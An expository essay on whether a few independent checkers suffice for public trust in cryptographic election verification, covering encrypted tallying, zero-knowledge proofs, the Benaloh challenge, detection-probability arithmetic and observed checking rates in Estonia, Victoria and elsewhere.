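# Whether a few independent checkers are enough for public trust in cryptographic verification

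## What a cryptographic check proves and who has to run it

Cryptographic verification techniques let outsiders confirm a result without seeing the secret data behind it. Researchers have developed them furthest for elections, where each vote must stay secret and the total must still be open to challenge. Some now propose using them to oversee artificial intelligence, where the secrets belong to companies and states. All of these systems need checkers, meaning people or bodies that run a verification step, such as voters, auditors, researchers or governments. Most people who could check never do, but defenders argue that a few checkers can serve everybody because a small number of random checks exposes any large fraud.

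Elections show why people use cryptographic checks. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) points out that the electorate needs evidence that the outcome is correct, as well as a correct outcome. The simplest evidence would be a public list of names and votes. Every voter could check her own entry and anyone could count the votes, but nobody would have any privacy. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2015), a pamphlet for election officials, identifies two faults in replacing the names with pseudonyms. Someone could force a voter to reveal her pseudonym, and a dishonest authority could give the same pseudonym to two people who are likely to vote alike. The pamphlet's third design encrypts each vote, and modern verifiable elections build on it.

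### One ballot from the phone to the total

Suppose Alice votes on her phone. Before the election, officials generate a pair of linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to turn a vote into unreadable text, but only the private key can turn it back. Careful designers split the private key among several trustees so that, say, three of five must cooperate to decrypt anything.

Alice's phone uses the public key to turn her choice into an encrypted ballot. It mixes in a fresh random number each time, so two ballots for the same candidate look different. Otherwise a snoop could encrypt every candidate's name and see which result matched Alice's ballot. Alice keeps a copy of the encrypted ballot, or a short code that stands for it, as a receipt that does not reveal her vote. The officials post the encrypted ballot on a public record, often called a bulletin board. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability*,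 a tutorial on electronic voting (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), everyone must be able to read this record, nobody must be able to remove or alter an entry, all readers must see the same contents, and the record must stay online until the checking is over.

The officials can now compute the total without decrypting any individual ballot. The tutorial shows how with a small example, in which every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The private key is 6 and the public key is 5⁶, which leaves 8. To encrypt the number 2, a phone picks a random number, say 3, and publishes the pair 5³ and 5² × 8³, which comes to (10, 12). A second phone encrypts the number 1 with the random number 5 and publishes (20, 11). Multiplying the two pairs position by position gives (16, 17). Because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, this new pair is an encryption of 2 + 1.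 The officials decrypt only this pair with the private key, which gives 5³, so the sum is 3.

Real systems use much larger numbers and count votes for different candidates in separate columns of zeros and ones. With three candidates, two columns are enough, so a vote for the first is (1, 0), for the second (0, 1) and for the third (0, 0). If two of three voters choose the first candidate and one chooses the second, the encrypted columns add up to 2 and 1, and the officials decrypt only those sums. Helios, an online system that universities and professional societies use for their own elections, counts this way. Other systems shuffle the encrypted ballots until nobody can link them to voters, and then decrypt them one by one.

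Since the officials hold the private key, they could still announce a false total. To rule that out, they publish a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Keeler and Smyth explain the idea with a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend. The friend hides both balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours answers correctly every time. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and the chance of twenty right guesses in a row is about one in a million. The friend ends up sure that the colours differ but still cannot tell which ball is red.

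A bystander would have less reason to be convinced, because the two friends might have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Election systems avoid this problem by generating the questions with a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that nobody can control. The prover first commits to certain values, and the hash function turns that commitment into the question the prover has to answer. The finished proof can then stay on the public record, where anyone can test it years later using only the public key, the encrypted ballots and the announced total.

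The proof shows only that the total matches the ballots on the record. It doesn't show whether Alice's phone encrypted the name she tapped or whether her ballot reached the record, so an election can be stolen even if the proof is valid.

### The three links

Verifiable elections therefore need checks at three links between the voter's choice and the total.

The first link is *cast as intended*, which means that the encrypted ballot contains the choice Alice made. This is hard to check because she cannot read the encrypted text herself. In the Benaloh challenge, she has the phone encrypt as many ballots as she likes and casts only one. She can make the phone open any of the others and compare the contents with her choice. The phone must commit to each encryption before it has any sign of which ballot she will cast, so a phone that cheats risks doing so on a ballot she opens. An opened ballot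 is no longer secret and cannot count, so the ballot Alice casts is always one she has not tested.

Twenty-one computer scientists call this procedure "highly counterintuitive for most voters" in *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), a statement they signed on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Other designs avoid the procedure but have their own drawbacks. Swiss Post's voting system has voters compare codes on the screen with secret codes on a sheet that the canton posts to them, so they must trust whoever prints the sheets. *An open engine for checking ballots*, by Kiniry and Zimmerman, describes VoteSecure, open-source voting software for other companies to build into their products. It lets a voter use a second device to inspect the very ballot she is about to cast. The Princeton signatories object that software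 on that device could extract the random numbers used in the encryption, which would let a voter prove her vote to a buyer.

The second link, *recorded as cast*, means that the encrypted ballot on the public record is the one Alice sent. She checks this by looking for her receipt on the record, which works only if no other ballot has the same receipt. If two supporters of one candidate get identical receipts, both find the same entry, leaving another for a cheat to fill. Researchers call this a clash attack, and Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira reported one against VoteSecure in January 2026. Kiniry and Zimmerman write that they have corrected three issues that independent researchers found in the first releases.

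The third link is *tallied as recorded*. To verify it, the checker runs a program that tests the zero-knowledge proof against the record. A further check compares the record with the list of people who voted, because a cheat can also add ballots for people who didn't vote.

### Who can run which check

*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) credits the cryptographers Sako and Kilian with distinguishing universal from individual verification, the distinction that matters most for the number of checkers. Anyone can run universal verification on the published data, and it covers the third link. Only the person concerned can carry out individual verification, which covers the first two.

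One honest and competent checker can do universal verification for the whole country. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) says an observer can do it "single-handedly". The data are the same for everybody and a sound program returns the same answer each time, so additional checkers find nothing that the first one missed. Benaloh and colleagues argue that one person who finds an error in the count can overturn the result, provided she gives evidence specific enough for others to confirm by hand.

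The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) assigns universal verification to auditors, who must use tools independent of the voting system and follow a procedure that others can observe. The Chancellery's explanatory report, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), adds that the cantons need not offer this check to voters. Benaloh and colleagues argue instead that a system only a privileged few can verify is not truly end-to-end verifiable. If public trust is the aim, they have the stronger case. A single honest checker is enough, but only if one of the checkers is honest, and open access lets people who doubt this choose their own. The checkers' competence is also uncertain. The Chancellery records that in 2019, after the source code became public, an independent evaluation found significant security flaws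 that earlier evaluations and certifications had missed.

Only the voter can check the first link, as *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) notes, because only she knows her vote. She also has to do it on the spot, before anyone knows the result. For the second link, she can give a copy of her receipt to a party or a newspaper and let them search the record, but a receipt that nobody checks gives no protection. Each check covers a single ballot, so if a thousand voters check, they learn about a thousand ballots and can draw only statistical conclusions about the rest.

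### Enough to detect and enough to believe

The claim that a few checkers suffice can mean that they test enough ballots to detect fraud, so that anyone who changed the result would very probably have altered at least one tested ballot. It can also mean that their checks give the public good reason to believe no such fraud took place. The second is harder to achieve, because people who checked nothing also need to know how many others checked, who they were and what happened when a check failed. Without that information, they can't tell whether an absence of complaints means that the checkers found nothing wrong or that hardly anyone checked.

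In 2015, for example, 280,000 people in the Australian state of New South Wales voted through an internet system named iVote. Voters could phone a service to hear their vote read back. The electoral commission announced that 1.7% of iVote users had done so and that none had identified any anomalies. More than a year later it emerged that 10% of verification attempts had failed to retrieve any vote. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that the same error rate across all iVote ballots would have been enough to change at least one seat. A failed lookup does not prove a lost vote, and the calculation assumes that unchecked ballots failed as often as checked ones. Even so, the checks had revealed a problem, and the public was wrongly reassured for more than a year.

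A check can also work without convincing everyone. The Swiss proofs hold as long as the printers produced the code sheets correctly and at least one of four separate control components, the computers that jointly register and process the votes, works properly. The Swiss Federal Chancellery accepts that the proof has little or no meaning for a voter who doubts these conditions.

### The argument for a few checkers

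According to Bernhard and colleagues, a verifiable election becomes a verified one only if there are enough diligent checkers, audits are random and unpredictable, and people report failures that authorities then act on. For a few checkers to secure public trust as well as detect problems, the checkers must also be independent and the public must accept their findings, so the case for a few checkers has five premises.

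1. The sample is random. A cheat cannot predict which ballots will face a check.
2. Enough people check.
3. Failures get reported and believed.
4. The checkers are independent, with no shared tool, funder, gatekeeper or assumption that would make them miss the same fault together.
5. The public accepts the checkers' word.

If all five hold, a few checkers are enough in both senses. The statistical argument depends on the first two. The detection probability, the chance that at least one altered ballot is checked and fails, rises quickly as the fraud grows, which is why Benaloh and colleagues write that in most cases "only a tiny fraction of voters" need to take part. The fifth concerns citizens more than cryptography, and France has made it a practical question by using third-party checkers, which are named outside bodies that run checks on the public's behalf.

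The sharpest current objection is the 2026 Princeton statement, signed by four of the pamphlet's six authors: Ronald Rivest, Philip Stark, Vanessa Teague and Poorvi Vora. The statement predicts that only a tiny fraction of voters will bother with a separate checking app, and warns that malware could make the app show false results to those who do. It adds that even if a few percent of voters check, a system can steal from everyone who does not. But the system would first have to know who will not check. The pamphlet calls it crucial to assume that the device cannot confidently predict that certain voters will leave their ballots untested. A phone that has learned its owner's habits might well be able to predict this.

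The more serious objection is to the third premise. According to Princeton CITP, a voter who catches the system cheating has no way to prove it to officials, and no official can cancel an election because a few people make claims without proof. The 2015 pamphlet had already acknowledged that without a way to settle such disputes, nobody may be able to tell a real error from an attempt to smear the system. So the main difference between the two documents is over whether phone voting can ever meet the conditions; they differ less on the logic. Kiniry and Zimmerman, who are more hopeful, leave the rules for how officials investigate a failed check to be defined for each complete system. They also accept that voters' checks are voluntary and offer protection only if voters do them. No public election has yet used VoteSecure, so there is no record of how many voters would check.

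## Why a small random sample catches a large fraud, and when it does not

Suppose a public record contains 100,000 encrypted ballots and a cheat has altered some of them. Voters check a random sample, and every check on an altered ballot fails. In *vVote*, a report on a voting system they designed for the Australian state of Victoria, Culnane, Ryan and colleagues (2014) calculate how likely the voters are to notice the fraud.

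Let r be the checking rate, meaning the share of ballots that get an effective check, and let F be the number of altered ballots. Any one altered ballot escapes with probability 1 − r. The fraud goes unnoticed only if all F of them escape, which happens with probability (1 − r)^F, so the detection probability is

1 − (1 − r)^F

The formula is exact if each voter independently checks her ballot with the same probability r. If someone instead draws a fixed number of ballots to check, the formula slightly understates the chance of catching the fraud, because each altered ballot that goes unchecked leaves fewer unchecked places for the others. The difference is tiny when the altered ballots are a small part of the total. In both cases, a voter who looks up her ballot but overlooks the error does not count toward r.

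Now suppose the announced winner leads by 2,000 votes. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so a cheat must have flipped at least 1,000 votes to produce the wrong winner. If voters check 1% of the ballots, they have a 99.996% chance of finding at least one flipped vote. If the lead is only 40 votes, 20 flips are enough, and voters who check 5% of the ballots catch the fraud only 64% of the time.

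The chance that a fraud escapes detection depends on the share of ballots checked at random, r, and the number of ballots altered, F, but not on the size of the electorate. When r is small, that chance is close to e^(−rF), where rF is the number of altered ballots that checkers can expect to hit. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, three expected hits give 95% confidence of catching the fraud, which requires a checking rate of r ≈ 3/F. A 1% checking rate therefore catches 1,000 alterations as reliably in a country with 10 million votes as in a city with 100,000. But 1% is 100,000 ballots in the country and 1,000 in the city, so the country needs a hundred times as many checks to catch a fraud of the same absolute size. A few checkers can protect an electorate of any size when the fraud grows in proportion to it. If a cheat alters 1% of all ballots, about 300 random checks give 95% confidence in either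 place.

| Altered ballots (F) | Caught at 1% checking | Caught at 5% checking | Caught at 10% checking | Rate needed for 95% | Rule of thumb, 3/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 87.8% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The rule slightly overestimates the checking rate needed when F is small, which is harmless. A bigger problem is that it counts a single failed check as success, though officials can easily dismiss one complaint as a voter's mistake. For a 95% chance of at least ten failed checks, the expected number of failed checks must be about 16 instead of three, so the checking rate has to be roughly five times as high.

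With two candidates, F is half the lead, rounded up. It is harder to calculate in Victoria, where voters rank the candidates. When a candidate is eliminated, their votes pass to others, so a few changed rankings early in the count might alter who wins. Culnane and colleagues expect the calculation to be manageable in most single-seat contests and much harder in the five-seat ones. They pass on Ron Rivest's suggestion that the authorities publish how much cheating the checks could have missed, and that anyone who disputes the result be required to produce a plausible set of changed votes that gives them the seat.

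A ballot also passes through several stages, and voters may check some of them more than others. In the Victorian system, a cheat could encrypt the candidates' names wrongly, print them in the wrong order, misprint the voter's choices, post the wrong ballot on the record or tamper with the shuffling before decryption. Culnane and colleagues show that the cheat's best strategy is to make all the alterations at the stage with the lowest checking rate, so that rate determines the guarantee for the whole election. Similarly, if staff at one polling station never told voters about a check, there is no evidence that the votes cast there are correct, however carefully people checked elsewhere.

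### What a clean result tells a doubter

The detection probability is the chance that checkers would catch a fraud if there were one. A citizen who hears that the checkers found nothing wants to know how likely it is that somebody stole the election all the same, and the answer depends partly on what she believed beforehand. Culnane and colleagues use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If she started with a probability q that a cheat had altered F ballots, her probability after a clean set of checks is

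p = (1 − r)^F × q / [(1 − r)^F × q + (1 − q)]

The numerator is the chance that there was a fraud and every check missed it. The denominator adds the chance that there was no fraud, in which case every check would come out clean. For simplicity, the model assumes that either no ballots were altered or exactly F were, since a cheat would presumably alter just enough to win.

If checks on 3% of ballots find no problem, a person who thought it 5% likely that 100 ballots had been altered would lower that estimate to about one in 400, and a person who thought it 50% likely would lower it to 4.5%. The tables in *vVote* also give the checking rate needed for a chosen level of confidence. To be 95% sure that nobody altered 100 ballots, someone who initially thought such fraud 10% likely needs a checking rate of 0.7%, while someone who thought it 99% likely needs 7.3%.

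Culnane and colleagues consider a 10% initial chance of a wrong result rather high when there is no sign of an attack. That seems reasonable for an official deciding how many checks to arrange. But someone who starts there is already 90% sure of the result, and checking at the 0.7% rate only raises that to 95%. Public trust depends more on people who start out suspicious, and they need ten times as many checks.

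### The 2014 Victorian election

Victoria used the system in its state election of November 2014, and the team published a statistical claim about the result. Each voter received a printed list of the candidates in random order and entered her rankings on a tablet, which printed them, without the names, on a separate receipt. She compared the two slips, destroyed the list and kept the receipt. The rankings don't reveal a vote without the order of the names, so she could later look up her receipt on a public website.

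The system took 1,121 votes, 973 of them at one polling place in London and the rest at 24 centres in Victoria that offered it to particular groups, such as blind voters. Burton, Culnane and Schneider (2018) report in *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* that voters made around 150 receipt lookups, a rate of 13.4%. The closest race was in the district of Prahran, where the winner led by 41 votes, so a cheat would have had to alter at least 21 votes to change the result. If 13.4% of votes are checked, the chance that none of the 21 altered votes is among them is 0.866^21, or 4.9%. Burton and colleagues therefore claim 95% confidence that nobody changed enough votes on the public record to alter the outcome, even in Prahran. They add that nobody complained of a missing or altered vote.

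The arithmetic is right, provided that each lookup was an effective check by a different voter. But the claim covers less than it seems to, because 1,121 votes across Victoria's 88 districts average about 13 per district, and Prahran may not have had 21 electronic votes to alter. In that case the paper votes protected the result there, and the lookups added little. Culnane and colleagues also report that many districts had too few electronic votes for the commission to publish them without endangering secrecy, so nobody could complete the verification of those votes.

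Printing, the least-checked stage, is a more serious problem. A voter could ask for a check that the printed order of names on her list matched the encrypted order, and would then get a fresh list to vote with. Staff did not tell voters about this option because the team thought it too subtle to explain on the spot. The electoral commission extensively checked the encrypted ballots before the polls opened, but those checks could not show whether the printers later put the names in the right order. If hardly any voters asked for a printing check, a cheat who tampered at that stage had almost no chance of being caught.

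Even for the website stage, how much the 95% figure reassures people depends on how strongly they already suspected fraud. By Bayes' rule, someone who put the chance of fraud at 50% before the election should lower it to 4.6% if the lookups find no problem, while someone who put it at 99% should still put it at 83%. In the survey of voters, Burton and colleagues had hoped to find that at least some people made the checks because they were worried about electronic voting, but they found no such pattern.

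### Cast or challenge

The Victorian team chose printed lists partly to avoid the Benaloh challenge (also called cast-or-challenge), which lets a voter test the device by having it open encrypted ballots before she casts one. A voter has to fill in a new ballot after every test, so in Victoria she might have had to rank some 30 candidates more than once.

The formula still applies to these checks, even though voters don't cast the ballots they test. If voters test each ballot with probability r, and the device cannot predict which ones, then a device that alters F ballots goes undetected with probability (1 − r)^F. Fixed habits make the tests predictable. For example, if a voter always tests one ballot and casts the next, a rigged device can encrypt the first correctly and alter the second.

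So voters have to be unpredictable, and researchers disagree about whether officials can give them a simple rule for it. In *Strategies for Voter-Initiated Election Audits*, Culnane and Teague (2016) treat the procedure as a game. The voter picks the round when she will cast her ballot, and the cheat picks the round when his device will first alter one. If they pick the same round, he steals the vote. If he picks an earlier round, she catches him, and if he picks a later one, she votes as she intended. Culnane and Teague looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side can improve by changing only its own, and concluded that no simple rule for voters is part of one. They argued that if voters may test only a limited number of ballots, the cheat always wins, because his device can safely alter a ballot once the tests run out. That makes the round before it the last real choice,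 and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

*Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* (Jamroga, 2023) finds a mistake in this backward argument. The argument works for the last ballot but fails for the one before, because the voter and the device choose at the same moment and the device still risks exposure. Jamroga also thinks Nash equilibrium is the wrong test. A Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds, fits better when voters follow published advice that a cheater can also read.

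His payoffs show how such advice could work. Suppose the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain from stealing a vote. If voters test every ballot with a probability just above 10%, however many they have already tested, then cheating on any ballot loses on average, so a would-be cheat does better to stay honest. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because once he stays honest, a voter has no reason to spend time on tests. But a voter who follows public advice out of duty would still test.

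Jamroga concentrates on an easier rule: the voter tests the first ballot with some small probability, and if she does, she always casts the second. With the same payoffs, that probability should be a little over one in eleven. The cheat then prefers to wait for the second ballot, since he knows the voter will cast it. He leaves alone the 91% of voters who cast at once and steals the votes of the 9% who ran a test. Jamroga accepts that a voter loses her vote as often as she tests, but counts the rule a success because each voter has a 91% chance of an intact vote, and a heavier penalty would improve the odds.

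This is less reassuring for an election than for a single voter. A cheater who alters only second ballots is never tested, so in an electorate of 100,000 he could steal about 9,000 votes without failing a check. A much heavier penalty would reduce that number, but the remaining thefts would still go unnoticed. *Audit-or-Cast* (2026), a new protocol built on the same choice, relies on Jamroga's result that simple random strategies come close to the best possible security, but that result holds for the payoffs in his game. To detect fraud across an electorate, voters also need a testing rule with no known last test.

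### When officials draw the sample

Officials can avoid relying on voters' habits by drawing the sample themselves. In a risk-limiting audit, which Nolan, Vazirinejad and colleagues trace to work by Philip Stark in 2008, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They keep drawing until the sample supports the announced winner strongly enough or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit, set in advance, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

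If even one voter finds her receipt missing from the record, something is wrong. Officials in such an audit instead compare the sample with the announced result, so a few misread ballots need not stop them, but they must read more ballots when the race is closer. They also know what share of ballots they are checking, whereas the Victorian authorities could only learn afterwards how many voters had looked up their receipts.

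The method needs paper ballots that voters saw before casting them, which phone voting does not produce. It also needs a complete list of ballots to sample from, called the sampling frame, because officials cannot draw a ballot that is not on the list.

Officials often sample whole precincts, so F must be the number of altered precincts. In *Effective audit policy for voter-verified paper ballots*, Appel (2007) calculated how many precincts New Jersey would need to recount, assuming that a cheat would not risk stealing more than a seventh of the votes in any one precinct. To steal 1% of the total, the cheat must then tamper with about 7% of the precincts. In a race for governor that is over 400 of the state's 6,320 precincts, and officials who recount 0.7% of all precincts have a 95% chance of finding one. A congressional district has 486 precincts, so the cheat needs only about 34, and officials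 must recount 8% for the same chance. In a state legislative district with 158 precincts they must recount 24%, and in a small town with ten precincts they must recount all ten. The rule r ≈ 3/F gives nearly the same percentages for the three larger races. The choice of unit matters just as much when inspectors sample AI chips, because a cheat may hide many chips in one place.

Appel himself doubts his assumption about the seventh. Neighbours may well notice that a precinct has voted out of character, but judges in New Jersey rarely order a recount on that ground, so a cheat might dare to steal far more votes from each of a few precincts. Appel therefore proposes to recount a random 1% of precincts after every election and to let any candidate demand, and pay for, a recount of up to seven more, which the candidate could choose because their results look odd. The random recounts would catch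 fraud spread thinly over many precincts, and the candidates' recounts would discourage large thefts in a few.

### When a cheat can guess who checks

Voters' own checks are rarely random. Suppose that voters check 5% of the ballots in the election with 100,000 votes, but that nine voters in ten check with probability 0.1% and the rest check with probability 49.1%. If a cheat alters 100 ballots without knowing which voters are likely to check, voters catch him 99.4% of the time. If he can alter only the ballots of voters who rarely check, they catch him 9.5% of the time. Even if he altered 1,000 of those ballots, he would have a better than one in three chance of escaping. If every voter checked with probability 1%, they would almost certainly catch him.

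Uneven checking therefore helps a cheat only if he knows who is unlikely to check. He needs to know this accurately, because if just two of his 100 targets are keen checkers, his risk of discovery rises from 9.5% to about 77%.

Some voters reveal by how they vote that they may be unable to check their ballots themselves. In the Victorian system, blind voters could not compare the two printed slips by eye, and using the audio mode revealed this to the tablet. The designers let these voters have the slips read aloud by any other tablet in the polling place, which works only if at least one of the tablets is honest. Culnane and colleagues point out that some people with poor sight could still read the printout, and that a dishonest tablet would have difficulty identifying them.

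Kiayias, Zacharias and Zhang, in *Ceremonies for End-to-End Verifiable Elections*, studied what happens when the device uses information from the voting session itself. They analysed Helios, which uses cast-or-challenge, and modelled each voter's habits as a random draw from those of the electorate. A voter tests some number of ballots, casts the next one, and afterwards either checks the public record or doesn't. If a test fails, she may or may not complain. The attacker in their model controls the election authority, the trustees and the devices people vote on, while voters have an honest second device for their checks.

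They prove that the election is open to manipulation if either of two patterns exists. One is a number of tests after which voters nearly always cast the next ballot, so the device can cheat at exactly that point. The other is a number of tests that predicts which voters won't check the public record. An attacker who notices this can leave the voting session alone and replace those voters' ballots afterwards. They also prove that Helios can detect large changes if neither pattern exists and enough voters complain when a test fails.

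In a poll of computer science students at the University of Athens, 59% of voters tested at least one ballot, but 93% of those testers cast the next ballot without testing it. A device that behaved honestly on the first ballot and cheated on the second would have faced a checking rate of only 7%.

The other case was the board elections of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members understand well why the checks matter. About 68% of the voters tested nothing, and only about 8% of those later checked the public record. A cheat who replaced ballots from the voters who tested nothing could change about 16 votes with a one in four chance of escaping notice. That number was the same for 100 voters as for 5,000, as expected from the detection formula. Sixteen votes are 16% of the total in a club of 100 and about 0.3% in an organisation of 5,000.

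Kiayias and colleagues compared this with real margins. In 2013, when 637 people voted, the last elected candidate beat the first loser by about 19 votes. They calculate that someone who replaced 19 ballots would have had a 19% chance of escaping detection. Someone who could move votes directly from the winner to the loser would have needed only ten, with about a 42% chance of escaping detection. Nobody has suggested that either happened. The figures assume that the behaviour the team measured applies to every year, but these voters were close to the best informed anywhere.

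The team then simulated voters who toss a coin before each ballot to decide whether to test it, up to a maximum number of tests, and toss once more to decide whether to check the record. They took 250,000 voters and assumed that no more than 0.1% complain. With a fair coin and at most three tests, their theorem could guarantee, with 90% probability, only that voters would detect changes to more than 29% of the votes. With at most ten tests, the figure fell to 0.9%. One voter in eight will test three times running and must then cast her fourth ballot, so the device can change that ballot without risking a test. This is Jamroga's last-round problem across a whole electorate. Only about one voter in a thousand reaches a limit of ten. The percentages are the limits of what the proof can guarantee, so an actual cheat might get away with changing fewer votes.

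Kiayias and colleagues conclude that a high level of security needs almost ideal behaviour by voters. It also needs people who notice a failed test and report it. Even frequent checking does not help much if a cheat can predict from what a voter has just done whether that voter will check.

### Hiding who abstained

In that analysis, the cheat knew the electorate's habits but not any particular voter's, because the model gives out voting credentials at random. Kiayias and colleagues observe that if the system identifies each voter during the session, the cheat can learn her personal profile and pick his method to suit it. He can also keep the profile for the next election.

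Crimmins, Rhea and Halderman turn this danger into a design requirement in *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote*. They call it unobservable verification, meaning that no adversary should be able to become convinced that a particular person did not check. The requirement deliberately protects only the identities of people who did not check. It does no harm if a cheat learns that some people checked, since he will avoid them, but if he learns the name of everyone who checked, he also knows who did not.

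Designers can easily break this rule by accident. One version of STROBE, an earlier scheme for postal voting, prints two sets of codes on each ballot, one to use and one to open as a test. If voters mark which set they want opened, the authority learns who took part and could target the others next time. Looking up a receipt can leak the same information. In Victoria the team counted lookups from the logs of the electoral commission's web server. A dishonest authority with such logs could see which receipts people had searched for, and over several elections it might learn which voters never search. A voter who downloads the whole record and searches it at home gives away much less, although the download may still show that she is interested in checking.

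Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, tries to quantify the threat from a cheat who has this kind of knowledge. His proposed voting scheme uses no cryptography. A machine like a lottery drum gives each voter a random number, and the authorities publish a list of the numbers with the votes beside them. In the worst case he considers, the attacker controls the voting machines, the servers, the drums and everybody's phones and computers. The attacker's malware records which numbers people search for and where they stop scrolling. The attacker uses these records to compile a stock of "safe votes", which belong to people who are very unlikely to check by hand.

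In Gat's example, 10 million votes split 51 to 49, so the leading candidate has 5.1 million. The attacker wants to flip 200,000 of these and knows 100,000 safe ones. He has to take the other 100,000 blindly from the remaining 5 million, so any of those voters who carefully checks a printed list has a 2% chance of finding their vote altered. In general, the chance is (M − K)/(A − K), where M is the number of votes he needs to flip, K the number he knows are safe, and A the number he can steal from. If 1,000 of these voters check, the expected number of failures is 20, and the probability of at least ten is about 99.5%. Gat asks for ten because the authorities might dismiss a single complaint.

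The reassuring result for 1,000 checkers, who are only 0.01% of the electorate, depends on Gat's attacker moving 200,000 votes. He needs that many only to swap the two shares exactly. A result of 51 to 49 is a lead of 200,000 votes, so moving 100,001 is enough to reverse it. Since he can move 100,000 votes safely, he has to risk only one more. The formula then gives each checker a one in 5 million chance of detecting the fraud, and 1,000 checkers would almost certainly find nothing.

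The model is still useful because it shows how the protection fails. While the attacker has fewer safe votes than he needs, every vote he is short adds to his risk, and even a modest number of careful checkers can catch him. Once he has enough safe votes, more checkers of the same kind do not help, because he never touches their ballots. Reducing the number of safe votes would help, for instance by getting people to check who have never done so before and whom he has no reason to expect.

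Culnane and colleagues suggest sending "mystery shoppers" to polling places to carry out extra checks on printed ballots, so that an attacker can no longer cheat safely at a quiet polling place. They would also combine voters' own checks with public ones that use dice or lottery balls to choose the ballots. The public checks work for blank ballots, because nobody's vote is on them yet, but checking a ballot that has been filled in and cast still depends on the voter who cast it. Gat adds a compulsory risk-limiting audit of the paper ballots, watched by party representatives, which limits how many votes the attacker can steal in Gat's worst case. Officials draw the ballot boxes after the polls have closed, so the attacker cannot use what he has learned about voters' habits to predict which boxes they will open.

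## How many people check

The checking rate in the detection formula depends on how many voters choose to check their ballots. Estonia has an unusually full record of this rate because its voters check their ballots through a server that logs every attempt.

### Estonia since 2013

Estonians have voted online since 2005. Heiberg and Willemson's *Verifiable Internet Voting in Estonia* recounts how a student showed during the 2011 parliamentary election that malware on a voter's computer could block or change a vote without the voter noticing. International observers then urged the country to consider a way for voters to detect this, and Estonia tried one in the 2013 local elections.

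The voter chooses a candidate on her computer, which encrypts the choice together with a random number, and she signs the result with her ID card. The computer then shows a QR code that contains the random number and a reference to her ballot. She scans the code with a phone app, which fetches the encrypted ballot from the server. The app encrypts each candidate on the list with the same random number until one result matches the ballot, then displays that candidate's name. Unlike the Benaloh challenge, this checks the ballot she actually casts.

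The designers considered an app that would ask the voter for her choice and answer yes or no, but a corrupt app could answer yes every time. The voter therefore has to compare the name the app shows with her choice herself. The server allowed 30 minutes for the check in 2013 and an hour in 2014, with at most three downloads of the same ballot, to make it harder for anyone to buy or force votes using the check.

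In 2013 Estonian voters checked 4,696 of the 136,853 ballots they sent online, or 3.43%. For the 2014 European Parliament election, Heiberg and Willemson report 4,250 checks on 105,170 ballots, or 4.04%. Both ballot totals include ballots that voters later replaced, since Estonians may vote online more than once and only the last vote counts.

The rate depends on whether one counts people or attempts. Heiberg, Parsovs and Willemson (2015), in *Log Analysis of Estonian Internet Voting 2013–2015*, used server logs to show that the 4,250 checks of 2014 were 4,250 people, who made 5,711 attempts. Counting attempts would raise the rate to 5.4%. In the 2015 parliamentary election, 7,563 of the 176,491 people who voted online checked, or 4.3%. Even the number of people who checked is not exactly the number of voters who checked their own ballots. In 2015, phones at more than one internet address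 checked 49 of the ballots, including one checked from eight addresses, apparently because some voters had posted their QR codes online.

The rate has since more than doubled. RIA's *I-voting* (2025), a page by Estonia's Information System Authority, reports that nearly 10% of online voters checked their votes in the 2024 European election, the highest rate so far, but doesn't give the number of people. For the local elections of October 2025, RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) and Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025), the electoral authorities' results page, give the number of online voters but no checking rate. The results page shows that 270,818 of 594,117 voters voted online. That is 45.6% of all votes, up from 21.2% in 2013, so far more now depends on the checks.

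### Elsewhere

Voters in other verifiable elections have checked at similar rates. In one sample of Helios users, about 23 of 747 checked, or 3.1%. Takoma Park, Maryland, elected its council in 2009 with Scantegrity, a paper-ballot system. Filling in an oval with a special pen revealed a short code, which the voter could write down and look up on a website afterwards. Roughly 1,700 people voted, and voters looked up about 4% of the ballots before the deadline for complaints. The 13.4% in Victoria in 2014 was much higher, but it came from barely 1,100 votes.

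Most online voters in Ontario's 2022 municipal elections had no way to check their ballots. About 200 municipalities took votes over the internet, and only a few of them let voters confirm what their ballots contained. In the others, the checking rate for the first link, from the voter's choice to the encrypted ballot, was zero.

The table shows how many altered ballots, at each checking rate, would give voters a 95% chance of finding at least one, and how many would give them the same chance of finding at least ten. It assumes that the checks fall at random and that every check on an altered ballot leads to a complaint.

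| Election | What the rate counts | Rate | Altered ballots, one failed check | Altered ballots, ten failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia 2013 | 4,696 checks, 136,853 ballots sent | 3.43% | 86 | about 450 |
| Estonia 2014 | 4,250 people, 105,170 ballots sent | 4.04% | 73 | about 380 |
| Estonia 2015 | 7,563 people, 176,491 online voters | 4.3% | 69 | about 360 |
| Estonia 2024 | share of online voters, no totals given | nearly 10% | about 30 | about 150 |
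| Helios sample | 23 of 747 people | 3.1% | 96 | about 500 |
| Takoma Park 2009 | ballots looked up in time, of some 1,700 | about 4% | about 75 | about 390 |

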